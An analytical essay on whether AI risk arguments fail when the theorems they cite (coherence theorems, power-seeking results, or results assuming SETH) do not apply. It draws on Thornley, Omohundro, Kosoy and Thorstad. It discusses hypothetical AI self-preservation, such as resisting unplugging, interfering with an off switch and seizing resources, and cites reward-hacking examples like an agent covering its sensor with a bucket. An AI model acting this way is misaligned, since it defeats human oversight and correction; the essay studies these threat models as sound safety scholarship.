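# Dismissing an AI risk argument because a cited theorem does not apply

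## What follows when a cited theorem does not apply

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous often cite mathematical theorems about how ideal agents behave. Most of these theorems come from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and from the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. People who worry about AI use them to support predictions about real machines. Critics reply that real machines do not meet the theorems' assumptions. The critics are often right about this, but whether the original argument fails is a separate question, and the two are easy to confuse.

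In a typical exchange, someone argues that a sufficiently capable AI system will seek power, meaning it will acquire resources and influence and avoid shutdown, because these help with nearly any task. They cite a theorem about optimal agents, which always take the best available action for their goal. A critic answers that no real system is optimal, since neural networks learn from limited data for a limited time and make mistakes. The critic concludes that the theorem does not apply, and therefore that capable AI will not seek power.

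If a cited theorem does not apply, it does not follow that the argument's conclusion is false. A theorem has the form "if A, then C", and it implies nothing about C in cases that don't meet its hypotheses, A. For example, every whole number divisible by four is even, but six is also even, though it is not divisible by four. Logicians call the inference from "if A, then C" and "not A" to "not C" denying the antecedent. We can call this mistake overcorrection when someone treats a cited theorem's failure to apply as a refutation of the argument that cited it.

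### Removing a reason and giving a contrary one

The philosopher John Pollock used an example about colour to distinguish two kinds of reason for giving up a belief. A wall looks red to you, so you believe it is red. Then you learn that a red lamp is shining on it. The wall would look red under that lamp whatever its colour, so you no longer have a reason to think it is red, though you have no reason to think it is some other colour either. You would have such a reason if a trustworthy friend told you the wall was white. Pollock called the lamp an undercutting defeater and the friend's testimony a rebutting defeater.

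The objection that no real system is optimal may show that the theorem does not apply, but it does not show that the conclusion is false. That would take evidence against the conclusion itself, such as evidence that systems acquire fewer unneeded resources as they become more capable, or an argument that training reliably punishes such behaviour.

An undercutting objection can still seriously weaken an argument. If the argument no longer supports its conclusion without the theorem, anyone who believed the conclusion only because of the theorem should stop believing it. Losing the only reason for a very specific or surprising claim may leave a person close to disbelieving it. The effect depends largely on whether the argument has an independent ground, a reason for the conclusion that uses neither the theorem nor the hypothesis that failed.

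Mathematicians meet the same situation inside proofs. Imre Lakatos built his book *Proofs and Refutations* around it, using a classroom dialogue about Euler's conjecture that, for any polyhedron, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. The teacher tries to prove this by removing one face, flattening the rest into a network, dividing the network into triangles, and removing the triangles one at a time. The proof relies on a lemma (a smaller claim used along the way) that removing a triangle never changes this total. A pupil objects that removing a triangle from the middle of the network takes away a face and nothing else, which does change it. So the lemma is false, but the conjecture still holds for the cube the class has been working with, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

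Lakatos called this a local counterexample, one that refutes a step of the proof but not the conjecture. A global counterexample refutes the conjecture itself. The class also finds one of these, a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its inside, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces and so gives 4 instead of 2. The teacher can answer the pupil's triangle by changing the proof to remove triangles from the outer boundary in a suitable order. Fixing the proof doesn't help with the hollow cube, so the class has to restrict the conjecture or give it up.

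A suboptimal AI system is a local counterexample to the argument about power. A highly capable system that does not seek power would be a global counterexample, but a less decisive one than the hollow cube, because the risk argument is usually about a tendency, which can have exceptions.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer science had a large, well-documented case of failed hypotheses in the autumn of 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a formula made of many short clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. Checking every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. A strong version, SETH, covers *k*-SAT, where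 clauses contain up to *k* variables. It states that the possible savings over checking every choice vanish as clauses grow longer, so for every ε > 0 there is some *k* for which no algorithm solves *k*-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$.

Nobody had proved either conjecture, but researchers used them as hypotheses in theorems of the form "if ETH holds, then this other problem has no algorithm faster than such-and-such". *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of such ETH-based lower bounds in the hundreds, if not thousands. In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently released algorithms that solve *k*-SAT, for every fixed *k*, in time roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. That exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of *n*, so ETH and SETH are both false.

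One of the best-known bounds that assumed SETH concerns edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The textbook algorithm takes time proportional to *n*² on strings of length *n*. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that if SETH is true, no algorithm can compute edit distance in time $n^{2-\delta}$ for any fixed δ > 0. Their paper's title included the condition in brackets, "Unless SETH Is False". The Boston Globe omitted it from its headline, "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution That Doesn't Exist". The World Economic Forum's *What are the limits of computer science?* (2015) quoted that headline, then added that the dependence on SETH left a significant loophole.

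The proof reduces satisfiability to edit distance. Given a formula with *N* variables, it splits the variables into two halves and lists all $2^{N/2}$ ways of setting each half. Each entry is written as a row of bits, one per clause, with 0 if that half-setting satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some row from the first list and some row from the second never have a 1 in the same position. Finding such a pair is the Orthogonal Vectors problem. The proof then encodes the two lists as two strings of length about $2^{N/2}$, whose edit distance shows whether the pair exists. If edit distance could be computed in time $n^{1.9}$, satisfiability would take about $(2^{N/2})^{1.9} = 2^{0.95N}$ steps (Zhou 2026, *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*), which would contradict SETH for long enough clauses.

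A fast algorithm for edit distance yields a fast algorithm for satisfiability. The October algorithms are fast for satisfiability, but nobody knows how to use them to get a fast algorithm for edit distance. Chukhin (2026) makes this point about Orthogonal Vectors in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, where the reductions "go only one way" and the new algorithms are not known to speed up that problem.

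As of November 2026, apparently no one has broken the edit distance bound. *Location-Aware Matching Statistics* (2026) reports that researchers have improved the quadratic algorithm only by polylogarithmic factors (powers of log *n*). Chukhin confirms this indirectly. The conjecture that Orthogonal Vectors needs essentially quadratic time is still open, and an $n^{1.9}$ algorithm for edit distance would have refuted it through the encoding just described.

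The theorem of Backurs and Indyk is still true, but the refutation of SETH showed that its premise is false, so the theorem no longer gives a reason to think edit distance is hard. The refutation alone did not produce a faster algorithm for edit distance or show that one exists. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, makes the general point: "The fact that ETH and SETH fail doesn't mean their implications are false."

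The edit distance bound also had nearly independent support. Its proof uses Orthogonal Vectors, so anyone willing to assume that problem is hard can derive the bound without SETH. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) applies the same reasoning to lower bounds on attention, a core operation of language models. The original papers stated those bounds under SETH, but their proofs also use Orthogonal Vectors, so the bounds hold without SETH if that problem is hard. Zhou instead re-derives the edit distance bound from a conjecture about a special family of formulas whose clauses lengthen as the formula grows, a case that the guarantee of OpenAI's algorithm does not cover.

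Neither replacement is as solid as SETH once seemed. Zhou's starting conjecture dates from 2026, so researchers have had little time to attack it. The Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is much older, but SETH was one of the reasons to believe it. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) lists several other central conjectures about running times that were refuted within a few weeks, and refutes another. Given how such conjectures have been faring, a cautious person could reasonably lower their confidence in the edit distance bound. That inference would be just as strong if Backurs and Indyk had never mentioned SETH.

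The refutation of ETH did break the bound for some other problems. ETH had implied that there is no subexponential algorithm for Vertex Cover, the problem of finding a smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. But Vertex Cover translates into 3-SAT without much growth in size, so a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT gives one for Vertex Cover, as *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains. The same paper studies problems that are hard to translate this way, most of them because the solution must form a single connected piece. Writing that requirement as a formula in the natural way takes on the order of *n* log *n* variables, too many for the new algorithms to help. Fischer found the same mixture after refuting the Hyperclique Hypothesis. Many lower bounds simply "lost their basis", while existing reductions immediately gave faster algorithms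 for a few problems.

For Vertex Cover, unlike edit distance, researchers had shown "if C, then A" as well as "if A, then C", so "not C" follows from "not A". A critic who wants to refute a conclusion by refuting a hypothesis needs the converse, "if C, then A". In the exchange about power, the converse would be "only optimal agents seek power", which few critics would defend, since people and companies accumulate resources without being optimal at anything.

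### Three ways a citation can fail

"The theorem does not apply" can mean several things. The simplest is that the theorem's hypothesis is false of the systems in question, and not even approximately true. This happened with SETH. Under SETH, the exponent for long clauses was near *n*, but the October algorithms bring it below any fixed fraction of *n*, so no slightly weakened version of SETH survives for clauses of fixed length. After a failure like this, the argument's conclusion needs independent support or has to be dropped.

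Other hypotheses are only approximately true, and ETH turned out to be one of them. The new exponent is smaller than *n*, but for large *n* it still exceeds $n^{0.99}$. In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed a weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues point out that it rules out only exponents such as $n^{0.99}$ and so remains plausible. They prove that many ETH-based bounds still hold under this older conjecture in slightly weaker form. For example, ETH excluded algorithms that find a round trip through every point of a planar network in time $2^{o(\sqrt{n})}$, and the older conjecture excludes time $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ for every ε > 0. Vertex Cover also keeps a slightly weaker bound. They contrast these results with a *WIRED* headline that had called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

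The weaker conjecture cannot be used to distinguish exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers some of that precision by deriving close versions of several of the sharper bounds from a standard assumption that ETH implies and that may well be true even if ETH is false.

The approximation is even better on inputs of any practical size. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could hold a larger input. The calculation covers only that algorithm, and somebody may find one that improves on exhaustive search for smaller inputs.

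When a theorem's assumptions are only nearly true, its conclusion may not hold even approximately. It took proofs to show that the ETH bounds weaken only gradually. An AI system that earns almost as much reward as an optimal one may still behave quite differently, because very different courses of action can earn almost the same reward. Someone who defends a risk argument by saying that real systems are close to optimal has to show that the theorem's conclusion still holds for such systems.

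A citation can also fail when every hypothesis holds, because the theorem's conclusion is not the one the argument needs. Suppose SETH had been true, and someone had cited the edit distance bound to show that biologists would never get a much faster way to compare long strings of DNA. The bound concerns exact answers on the worst possible inputs. It does not rule out faster measures that serve a similar purpose, such as comparing how often each short substring occurs, which *Location-Aware Matching Statistics* notes takes only linear time. A theorem about optimal agents can fall short in the same way if it covers most of the goals one could write down but the argument needs a claim about the goals that training produces. In that case, showing that real systems are optimal would not make the theorem support the argument.

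### The ideas behind the theorems

The theorems in AI risk arguments draw on ideas such as expected utility maximisation. An expected utility maximiser scores each possible outcome, weights the scores by probability, and picks the option with the highest average. If it must choose between a sure outcome that it scores at 60 and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of an outcome scored at 100 and a 30 per cent chance of one scored at 0, it takes the gamble, which averages 70. The scores, or utilities, record what the agent prefers and how strongly, and need not measure money or pleasure.

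A dominated strategy is a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Someone who pays a pound to swap an apple for an orange, and then another pound to swap back, has followed a dominated strategy, because they end up with the same apple and two pounds less. According to the coherence argument, capable agents will avoid such plans and so will act as expected utility maximisers. Its proponents cite a family of theorems to support the step from avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility.

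Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal. A machine that proves theorems and one that runs a port could both use more computing power, and neither achieves much after someone switches it off. The claim is about what would be useful to a system, so predicting what the system will do also requires assuming that it recognises the usefulness and acts on it. The power-seeking theorems are formal results showing that, in some model, most goals favour actions that keep more options open.

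People can agree that real AI systems violate the hypotheses of all these theorems and still disagree about how much that matters, because they disagree about what role the theorems play in the argument. Some think the argument needed its theorem and has lost its support. Others think the theorem only illustrated a point that ordinary reasoning about means and ends establishes without it. Still others respond as Lakatos's teacher did to the faulty lemma, and replace the theorem with a more general one whose hypotheses real systems can meet.

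## The view that the argument needed the theorem

One reason to think the argument can't support its conclusion without the theorem is that it tried to predict so much. Its proponents wanted to describe machines that nobody had built, whatever their design, in the exact terms of a mathematical theory. Nobody could observe such machines, and common sense about how capable agents behave is too imprecise to yield that theory. A theorem covering every possible agent would have supplied the missing justification.

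### The coherence argument

The philosopher Elliott Thornley put the argument into explicit form in 2023, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*. In his reconstruction it runs roughly as follows:

1. There are theorems which state that any agent that does not act as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
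3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will act as expected utility maximisers.

An agent "acts as" an expected utility maximiser if some set of scores and probabilities would yield the choices it makes, whether or not it calculates anything. Another philosopher, Adam Bales, presents much the same argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. He says it was inspired by two papers by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and a 2019 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous.

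The conclusion sounds harmless by itself, but proponents typically add that such agents will probably pursue goals in a recognisable way, acquire power and resources to achieve them, and resist attempts to shut them down or change those goals.

In the comments under his post, Thornley explains that he is denying even a weak reading of "liable" in the first premise, on which every agent that fails to maximise expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation, however unlikely. His objection therefore doesn't depend on how common such situations are, unlike the objection that a machine with slightly odd preferences will never meet the trader who exploits them. The weak reading also makes the second premise more demanding than it looks, because the conclusion follows only if advanced agents avoid dominated strategies in every possible situation, including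 ones they will never face.

### Omohundro's derivation

Thornley believes the first premise originated with Omohundro. In a September 2007 lecture, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro 2007), Omohundro explained why he wanted a new kind of proof. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had based expected utility theory in the 1940s on axioms, conditions that a rational agent was supposed to accept. Omohundro thought it would be hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history must obey any particular axioms, and more convincing to show that breaking them leaves a system worse off. He therefore restated the theory in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit from its own point of view.

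Omohundro's first example is a person who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. This person drives in a circle, spending time and fuel, and never ends up better off. Other vulnerabilities involve uncertainty, as when someone accepts each of several bets from a bookmaker and the bets together lose them money however the roulette wheel lands. He then states the theorem that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities "must behave as a rational economic agent".

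Omohundro also gave a reason to think that machines would get rid of their vulnerabilities even though animals often don't. Evolution removes only the mistakes that animals get the chance to make. His example was a male bird that flew at the bumper of his family's car every day for a month, mistaking its reflection for a rival. The bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers, so evolution had not removed the mistake. He argued that a self-improving system, by contrast, would examine its own design for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. This is an early version of the second premise.

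The theorem was supposed to hold for every kind of system. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) applies the argument to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms because he thinks they all face the same pressures. He also credits economists with proving that any agent must maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation. He then deduces what he calls drives. For example, he argues that a robot built only to play chess will resist being unplugged, because it could then play no chess, and will try to take over other computers because they would help it play more.

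The abstract of Omohundro (2007), *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same ambitious claim that self-improvement causes systems to converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work. The proof is in the appendix. According to Thornley, Omohundro presents it as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms".

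### The axioms

The original theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. Write X ≽ Y when the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y when it strictly prefers X, so that X ≽ Y holds but Y ≽ X does not. The four axioms are:

- Completeness: for all X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
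- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then for every Z and every probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1, $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities *p* and *q*, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y$ and $Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$.

Independence means that if you prefer tea to coffee, you also prefer a coin flip between tea and nothing to a coin flip between coffee and nothing. Continuity means that for some gain, you would accept a small enough probability of any outcome, however bad. Someone who would refuse a pound if it came with any risk of death, even one in a trillion trillion, violates continuity.

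Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function *u* represents them by its average. EconPort, an economics teaching site, gives the formula for a gamble *g* with outcomes $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$:

$$u(g) = p_1u(a_1) + p_2u(a_2) + \dots + p_nu(a_n)$$

The theorem implies that agents with these preferences maximise expected utility and that all others do not. It does not imply that the others are worse off as a result, whether by losing money, being exploited or pursuing dominated strategies.

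Completeness rules out preferential gaps, in which an agent has no preference between two options and still has none after a small improvement to one of them. It can seem too obvious to need an argument, because an agent always has to choose something. Thornley illustrates a preferential gap with someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. They prefer neither, and they still prefer neither when somebody adds a dollar to the egg. If they had been exactly indifferent, the dollar would have made them prefer the egg.

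No utility function can represent this person's preferences. They prefer neither the egg nor the album, so the function would have to give both the same number. They also prefer neither the album nor the egg with the dollar, so those two would have to get the same number as well. The egg would then score the same with or without the dollar, but the person prefers the egg with the dollar.

### The two errors in the derivation

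Thornley's first criticism of Omohundro's appendix is that it ignores completeness. Without that axiom, an argument against circular preferences proves much less than Omohundro needed. The owner of the egg and the album has no circular preferences, and so will never drive round San Francisco Bay like the traveller in Omohundro's example, but still does not maximise expected utility.

Omohundro also treated the absence of cycles as if it were transitivity. Suppose you cannot taste the difference between coffee with no sugar and coffee with half a spoonful, or between half a spoonful and a whole one, but you prefer no sugar to a whole spoonful. Then you like a whole spoonful at least as much as half, and half at least as much as none, but you like a whole spoonful less than none. This violates transitivity even though your strict preferences contain no cycle.

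The second error is to ignore continuity. Omohundro described his argument about choices under known probabilities as a simpler variant of one that Green published in 1987. Thornley points out that Green assumed continuity and every other von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence, and claimed to offer "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence. An argument with three of the four axioms as premises cannot derive all four from a lack of vulnerabilities.

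One candidate for a better proof is the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book, which gives a money-pump argument for each axiom. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off. Gustafsson states that his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they all depend on his argument for completeness. Thornley argues that an agent can escape the money pump in that argument by remembering what it has turned down. Money-pump arguments also rely on contestable assumptions about how agents choose, so their conclusions are not theorems. And Gustafsson concludes that rational agents *ought* to satisfy the axioms, whereas the coherence argument needs the claim that advanced machines *will* satisfy them.

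### The other cited theorems

People who make the coherence argument rarely rely on von Neumann and Morgenstern alone. They refer to a family of theorems, so Thornley checked the others too.

Leonard Savage's theorem also derives expected utility from a set of axioms, but its probabilities come from a different source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats von Neumann and Morgenstern's probabilities as objective chances, like those of a roulette wheel, and Savage's as degrees of belief, which he works out from the agent's preferences. That makes Savage's theorem more useful for an agent facing an uncertain world, but it isn't about dominated strategies either. Neither is the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, another result of the same type.

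Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses. Someone might be 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent confident that it won't. They will then pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains and 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it doesn't, so they spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather. The general result is that a bookmaker can do this to an agent if and only if the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability. A companion result covers how beliefs should change as evidence arrives. Both results constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences, so the owner of the egg and the album could have flawless beliefs.

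Cox's theorem is also about belief and involves neither preferences nor losses. If degrees of belief satisfy certain axioms, they have the same structure as probabilities.

The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. It covers policies, which are rules for choosing an action based on what the agent observes, such as a doctor's rule of treating every patient who tests positive. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Under the theorem, a policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, all above zero, over the possible circumstances if and only if no other policy dominates it. So if no other policy dominates the doctor's rule, the rule is optimal for some probability of illness between 0 and 1.

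This result connects dominance to expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. To compare how well policies do for patients who are ill, the doctor must first rank what might happen to them, such as a longer life in pain and a shorter one without it. If the doctor has a preferential gap between those two, the theorem does not apply, so it cannot show that agents with such gaps are open to dominated strategies.

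Several commenters complained that Thornley's claim was true only because of how he defined "coherence theorem". They found it misleading for the title to deny that there are any, since the theorems are real and have something to do with coherence. One said that by the same reasoning, a person could claim there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem can fail. Thornley replied that people may use the label as they like, but whatever they call a coherence theorem, the argument's first premise will either be false or fail to support the conclusion.

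He seems to be right about that. If we put the complete class theorem into the argument, the first premise becomes the true claim that an agent with complete and transitive preferences that avoids dominated policies maximises expected utility. But the conclusion then needs a third premise, that sufficiently advanced agents will have complete and transitive preferences, and none of the theorems Thornley examined establishes it.

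### How far authors relied on theorems

Thornley's appendix quotes fourteen papers, posts and reference pages to show that people meant the theorems literally, which a defender could deny. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* refers to "a large family of coherence theorems" and compares them to spotlights pointed at a single mathematical structure. The page *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* calls them a "powerful family of theorems". Another post cites such results as support for the view that utility maximisers are inevitable. A critic summarised the argument as a chain from avoiding Dutch books to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and from there to AI risk.

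The quotations vary in how much they claim. One says that the losing situations "may not arise", and a commenter doubted that almost any of the people quoted believed that every sufficiently advanced AI must maximise expected utility. Thornley's weak version of the claim already allows for situations that never arise, so adding that proviso does not make the claimed theorem true. The appendix is good evidence that writers cited theorems as support and often described them wrongly. It is weaker evidence that they had no other reasons, since a quotation about a theorem rarely shows what the writer would believe without the theorem.

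More formal assessments also counted theorems as evidence. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) examined the case that AI systems with the wrong goals will seek power at humanity's expense. She found strong empirical evidence that systems exploit badly specified objectives but, as of 2023, no convincing real-world example of a system seeking power. She still rated the "formal and theoretical case" for power-seeking in capable, goal-directed systems as relatively strong, citing three papers as formal proofs that instrumental convergence holds for various kinds of AI system. One covers optimal agents, another extends the result to some agents that are not optimal, and the third covers agents that have learned a goal through training.

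Without direct observations, arguments about these risks had to rely more on theory. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who worked on the risks. One guessed that their case was 60 per cent conceptual arguments and 40 per cent empirical examples, but admitted to more or less inventing the numbers. Another agreed that details of what current systems could do mattered little to their view.

In an appendix, the review says it is disputed how far coherence theorems apply to future AI, and cites both Thornley and Bales. It also describes the informal argument for instrumental convergence as simple and intuitively plausible before turning to the proofs. Without the proofs, Hadshar might have reached a similar verdict with a little less confidence.

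### Why theorists wanted proofs

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of arguments for existential risk, gives a historical reason to think that the argument needed the theorems. Thorstad writes that theorists began offering power-seeking theorems "precisely because" informal arguments had "proved unpersuasive". If so, a defender who gives up the theorem returns to an informal argument that had already failed to convince people.

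Thorstad is responding to an informal argument that developers will deploy many systems whose goals differ from what people want, and that such systems will pursue some of those goals to the point of disempowering humanity. He accepts that AI systems can acquire the wrong goals. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he doubts that such failures will lead to indifference to human disempowerment. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. The exchange shows that a fairly ordinary model can recognise a terrible plan, but it is much weaker evidence about what a more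 capable system would do when it had the means to act and a difficult goal to meet.

Thorstad does not cite any theorist who says they sought a theorem because readers were unpersuaded, so his history is an interpretation. People also prove theorems to find out which assumptions an argument uses, or because the mathematics interests them. An argument that fails to persuade sceptics may still be sound. But if Thorstad is right, some readers may have believed the conclusion only because a theorem seemed to prove it, and they now have good reason to change their minds.

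Thorstad also distinguishes three claims about power: that it would be useful to many agents, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would be useful to him, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the third and strongest claim, and he thinks a strong claim needs a correspondingly strong argument.

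Thorstad asks the same of policy, arguing that large-scale public concern should rest on a correspondingly strong argument. His examples of such concern are the summit that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received for work on such risks, and SB 1047, a bill that the California legislature passed in 2024. One of Hadshar's interviewees had heard a similar objection from "really smart people", and conceded that the evidence was weaker than the kind normally used to judge policies, at least very expensive ones.

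That qualification about expense matters because different measures require different amounts of evidence. Halting an industry based on a theorem that does not apply would be hard to defend. Funding research into whether the danger is real requires much less evidence, and a failed proof may even make such research more valuable. Hadshar takes this more cautious line and concludes that being unable to rule out an existential catastrophe is itself cause for serious concern.

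### What the critics conclude

None of these authors infers that AI is safe. Thornley calls coherence arguments "a moderately important part" of the basic case for existential risk, which leaves room for other arguments. He concludes that the theorems do not exist and that money-pump arguments give little reason to expect advanced agents to maximise expected utility. In the comments he goes further and says that the general claim in the first premise is provably false, because an agent with preferential gaps can follow a policy that keeps it from pursuing dominated strategies. But this shows only that such an agent is possible. Training might still produce expected utility maximisers, and an agent with preferential gaps might still be dangerous.

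Thorstad says that the leading arguments he examined "do not establish" that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He concludes that doubts about the risk may make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive causes by comparison. But he also thinks the argument could improve if its proponents stated what they assume about how AI systems are designed, how well those systems learn and what they learn from.

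## The view that the theorem only illustrated the argument

Some of Thornley's critics accepted most of his findings about the theorems but still thought the case for AI risk was intact. They expected capable AI to pursue goals for ordinary reasons, and saw the theorems as a way to make that idea precise. A physics teacher might similarly use a frictionless slope to explain why a sledge slides downhill. A student who objects that real slopes have friction is right, but sledges still slide down most snowy hills.

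### Kosoy's argument

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, developed this view in a comment under the post that Thornley published as EJT. She thought he had picked a weak opponent. She argues that goal-directed systems are worth studying because people want AI to achieve goals for them, they worry about systems with bad goals, and stopping such systems is itself a goal. Studying them requires suitable mathematics, and Kosoy considers the theorems moderate evidence that expected utility belongs in it, because their axioms fit our intuitions about what it means to pursue a goal rationally. Disputing one of the axioms, as Thornley disputes completeness, does not remove all of that evidence.

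Most of her evidence comes from theories built on expected utility, including control theory, learning theory and game theory. An engineer designing an autopilot may look for the settings that minimise the expected penalty for drifting off course and burning fuel. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise its average total reward. Game theorists usually assume that players facing an uncertain result try to maximise their average payoff. Kosoy thinks the success of these fields shows that expected utility captures something central about goal-directedness. To overturn her case, a critic would have to show where these theories fail and offer a better alternative.

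Her example of how to do this is infra-Bayesianism, a theory she helped to develop. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions and judge each option by its worst average result under any of them. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Such an agent may prefer a £100 bet on a fair coin flip both to a £100 bet on red and to a £100 bet on black. An expected utility maximiser could not have both preferences, because it would have to consider red and black each less than 50 per cent likely. So Kosoy herself has given up part of the standard theory because she had something she thought was better.

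Her argument supports a different conclusion from the one Thornley attacked. He was asking whether advanced agents will act as expected utility maximisers, and she was asking which mathematics to use for agents that have goals. Two of her three reasons for studying such agents don't help to predict whether they will exist, just as fear of burglars is a good reason to study burglary but isn't evidence that there are any nearby. The other reason does help, since developers will probably try to build what people want. It also supports the prediction independently, because it relies on neither the theorems nor completeness.

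The success of control theory is weaker evidence about future AI than it may appear. An autopilot minimises expected cost because an engineer programmed it to. We can infer little from that about a system whose goals, if it has any, come from training in a form nobody wrote down.

Thornley accepted all of Kosoy's steps except the last, in which she called disputing the axioms a weak move. He replied that the argument he had attacked, even if it was a weak opponent, had long been prominent on the forum LessWrong, and that whether it was correct had practical consequences. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published their attempts to specify a useful agent that would let people shut it down, but they did not find a satisfactory formula. Thornley thinks this was because they considered only agents with complete preferences, which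 they believed coherence arguments required. A useful agent of that kind will often have a preference about whether somebody presses its off switch, and a preference either way gives it a reason to interfere. Thornley hopes to build agents that instead have a preferential gap between the switch being pressed and not being pressed.

Kosoy answered that people should then debate his proposal directly, and that coherence arguments, broadly understood, still made her sceptical of it. But researchers who believe that a theorem rules out a type of agent are unlikely to propose an agent of that type. Even if the case for risk never depended on completeness, this mistaken belief could have kept people from looking for a safer design.

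### Many theorems and one structure

Yudkowsky's comparison of the theorems to spotlights on a single structure was also an argument about evidence. He claimed that expected utility is the only account of decision-making with such a large family of results behind it. If so, a gap in one theorem should not matter much, because the others would still support the same conclusion.

This view works only if the theorems support the conclusion independently. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey all assume completeness, as does the complete class theorem, so an objection to that assumption applies to all four.

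The results about belief make a similar assumption. Standard Dutch book arguments assume that each agent has a single price for each bet, at which it would buy or sell. A cautious person might buy a £1 bet on rain for 40p or less, sell one for 60p or more, and do neither at prices in between. A bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from this person, though no single probability describes their attitude to rain. Cox's theorem likewise assumes that one number measures how plausible each claim is.

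The theorems all assume complete preferences, which limits how much they can prove together. No agent with a preferential gap maximises expected utility, so a system cannot be more likely to maximise expected utility than to have complete preferences. Someone who thinks an advanced system has a 40 per cent chance of having complete preferences should give it at most a 40 per cent chance of maximising expected utility, and more theorems that assume completeness would not raise that limit.

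The agreement between the theorems is still evidence about the things they do not share. The theorems about preferences and policies start from different assumptions but all arrive at a weighted average, which suggests that averaging doesn't just result from one particular list of axioms. Similarly, in the 1930s, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and other logicians defined "computable" in very different ways, and the definitions turned out to be equivalent. Most people take that as a sign that they had found an important concept.

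Averaging is also possible without completeness. Some theorems represent an agent with preferential gaps by a set of utility functions, and the agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set gives the first a higher average. For the owner of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, one function scores the egg far higher and another scores the album far higher. An extra dollar doesn't change either ranking, but both functions score the egg with the dollar above the egg alone.

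A defender of Yudkowsky can therefore say that the theorems were right about averaging and wrong only about the number of utility functions. But that number can affect how dangerous an agent is. If Thornley's proposal works, an agent with a gap in its preferences about its off switch will leave the switch alone, while an agent with a single utility function may interfere with it.

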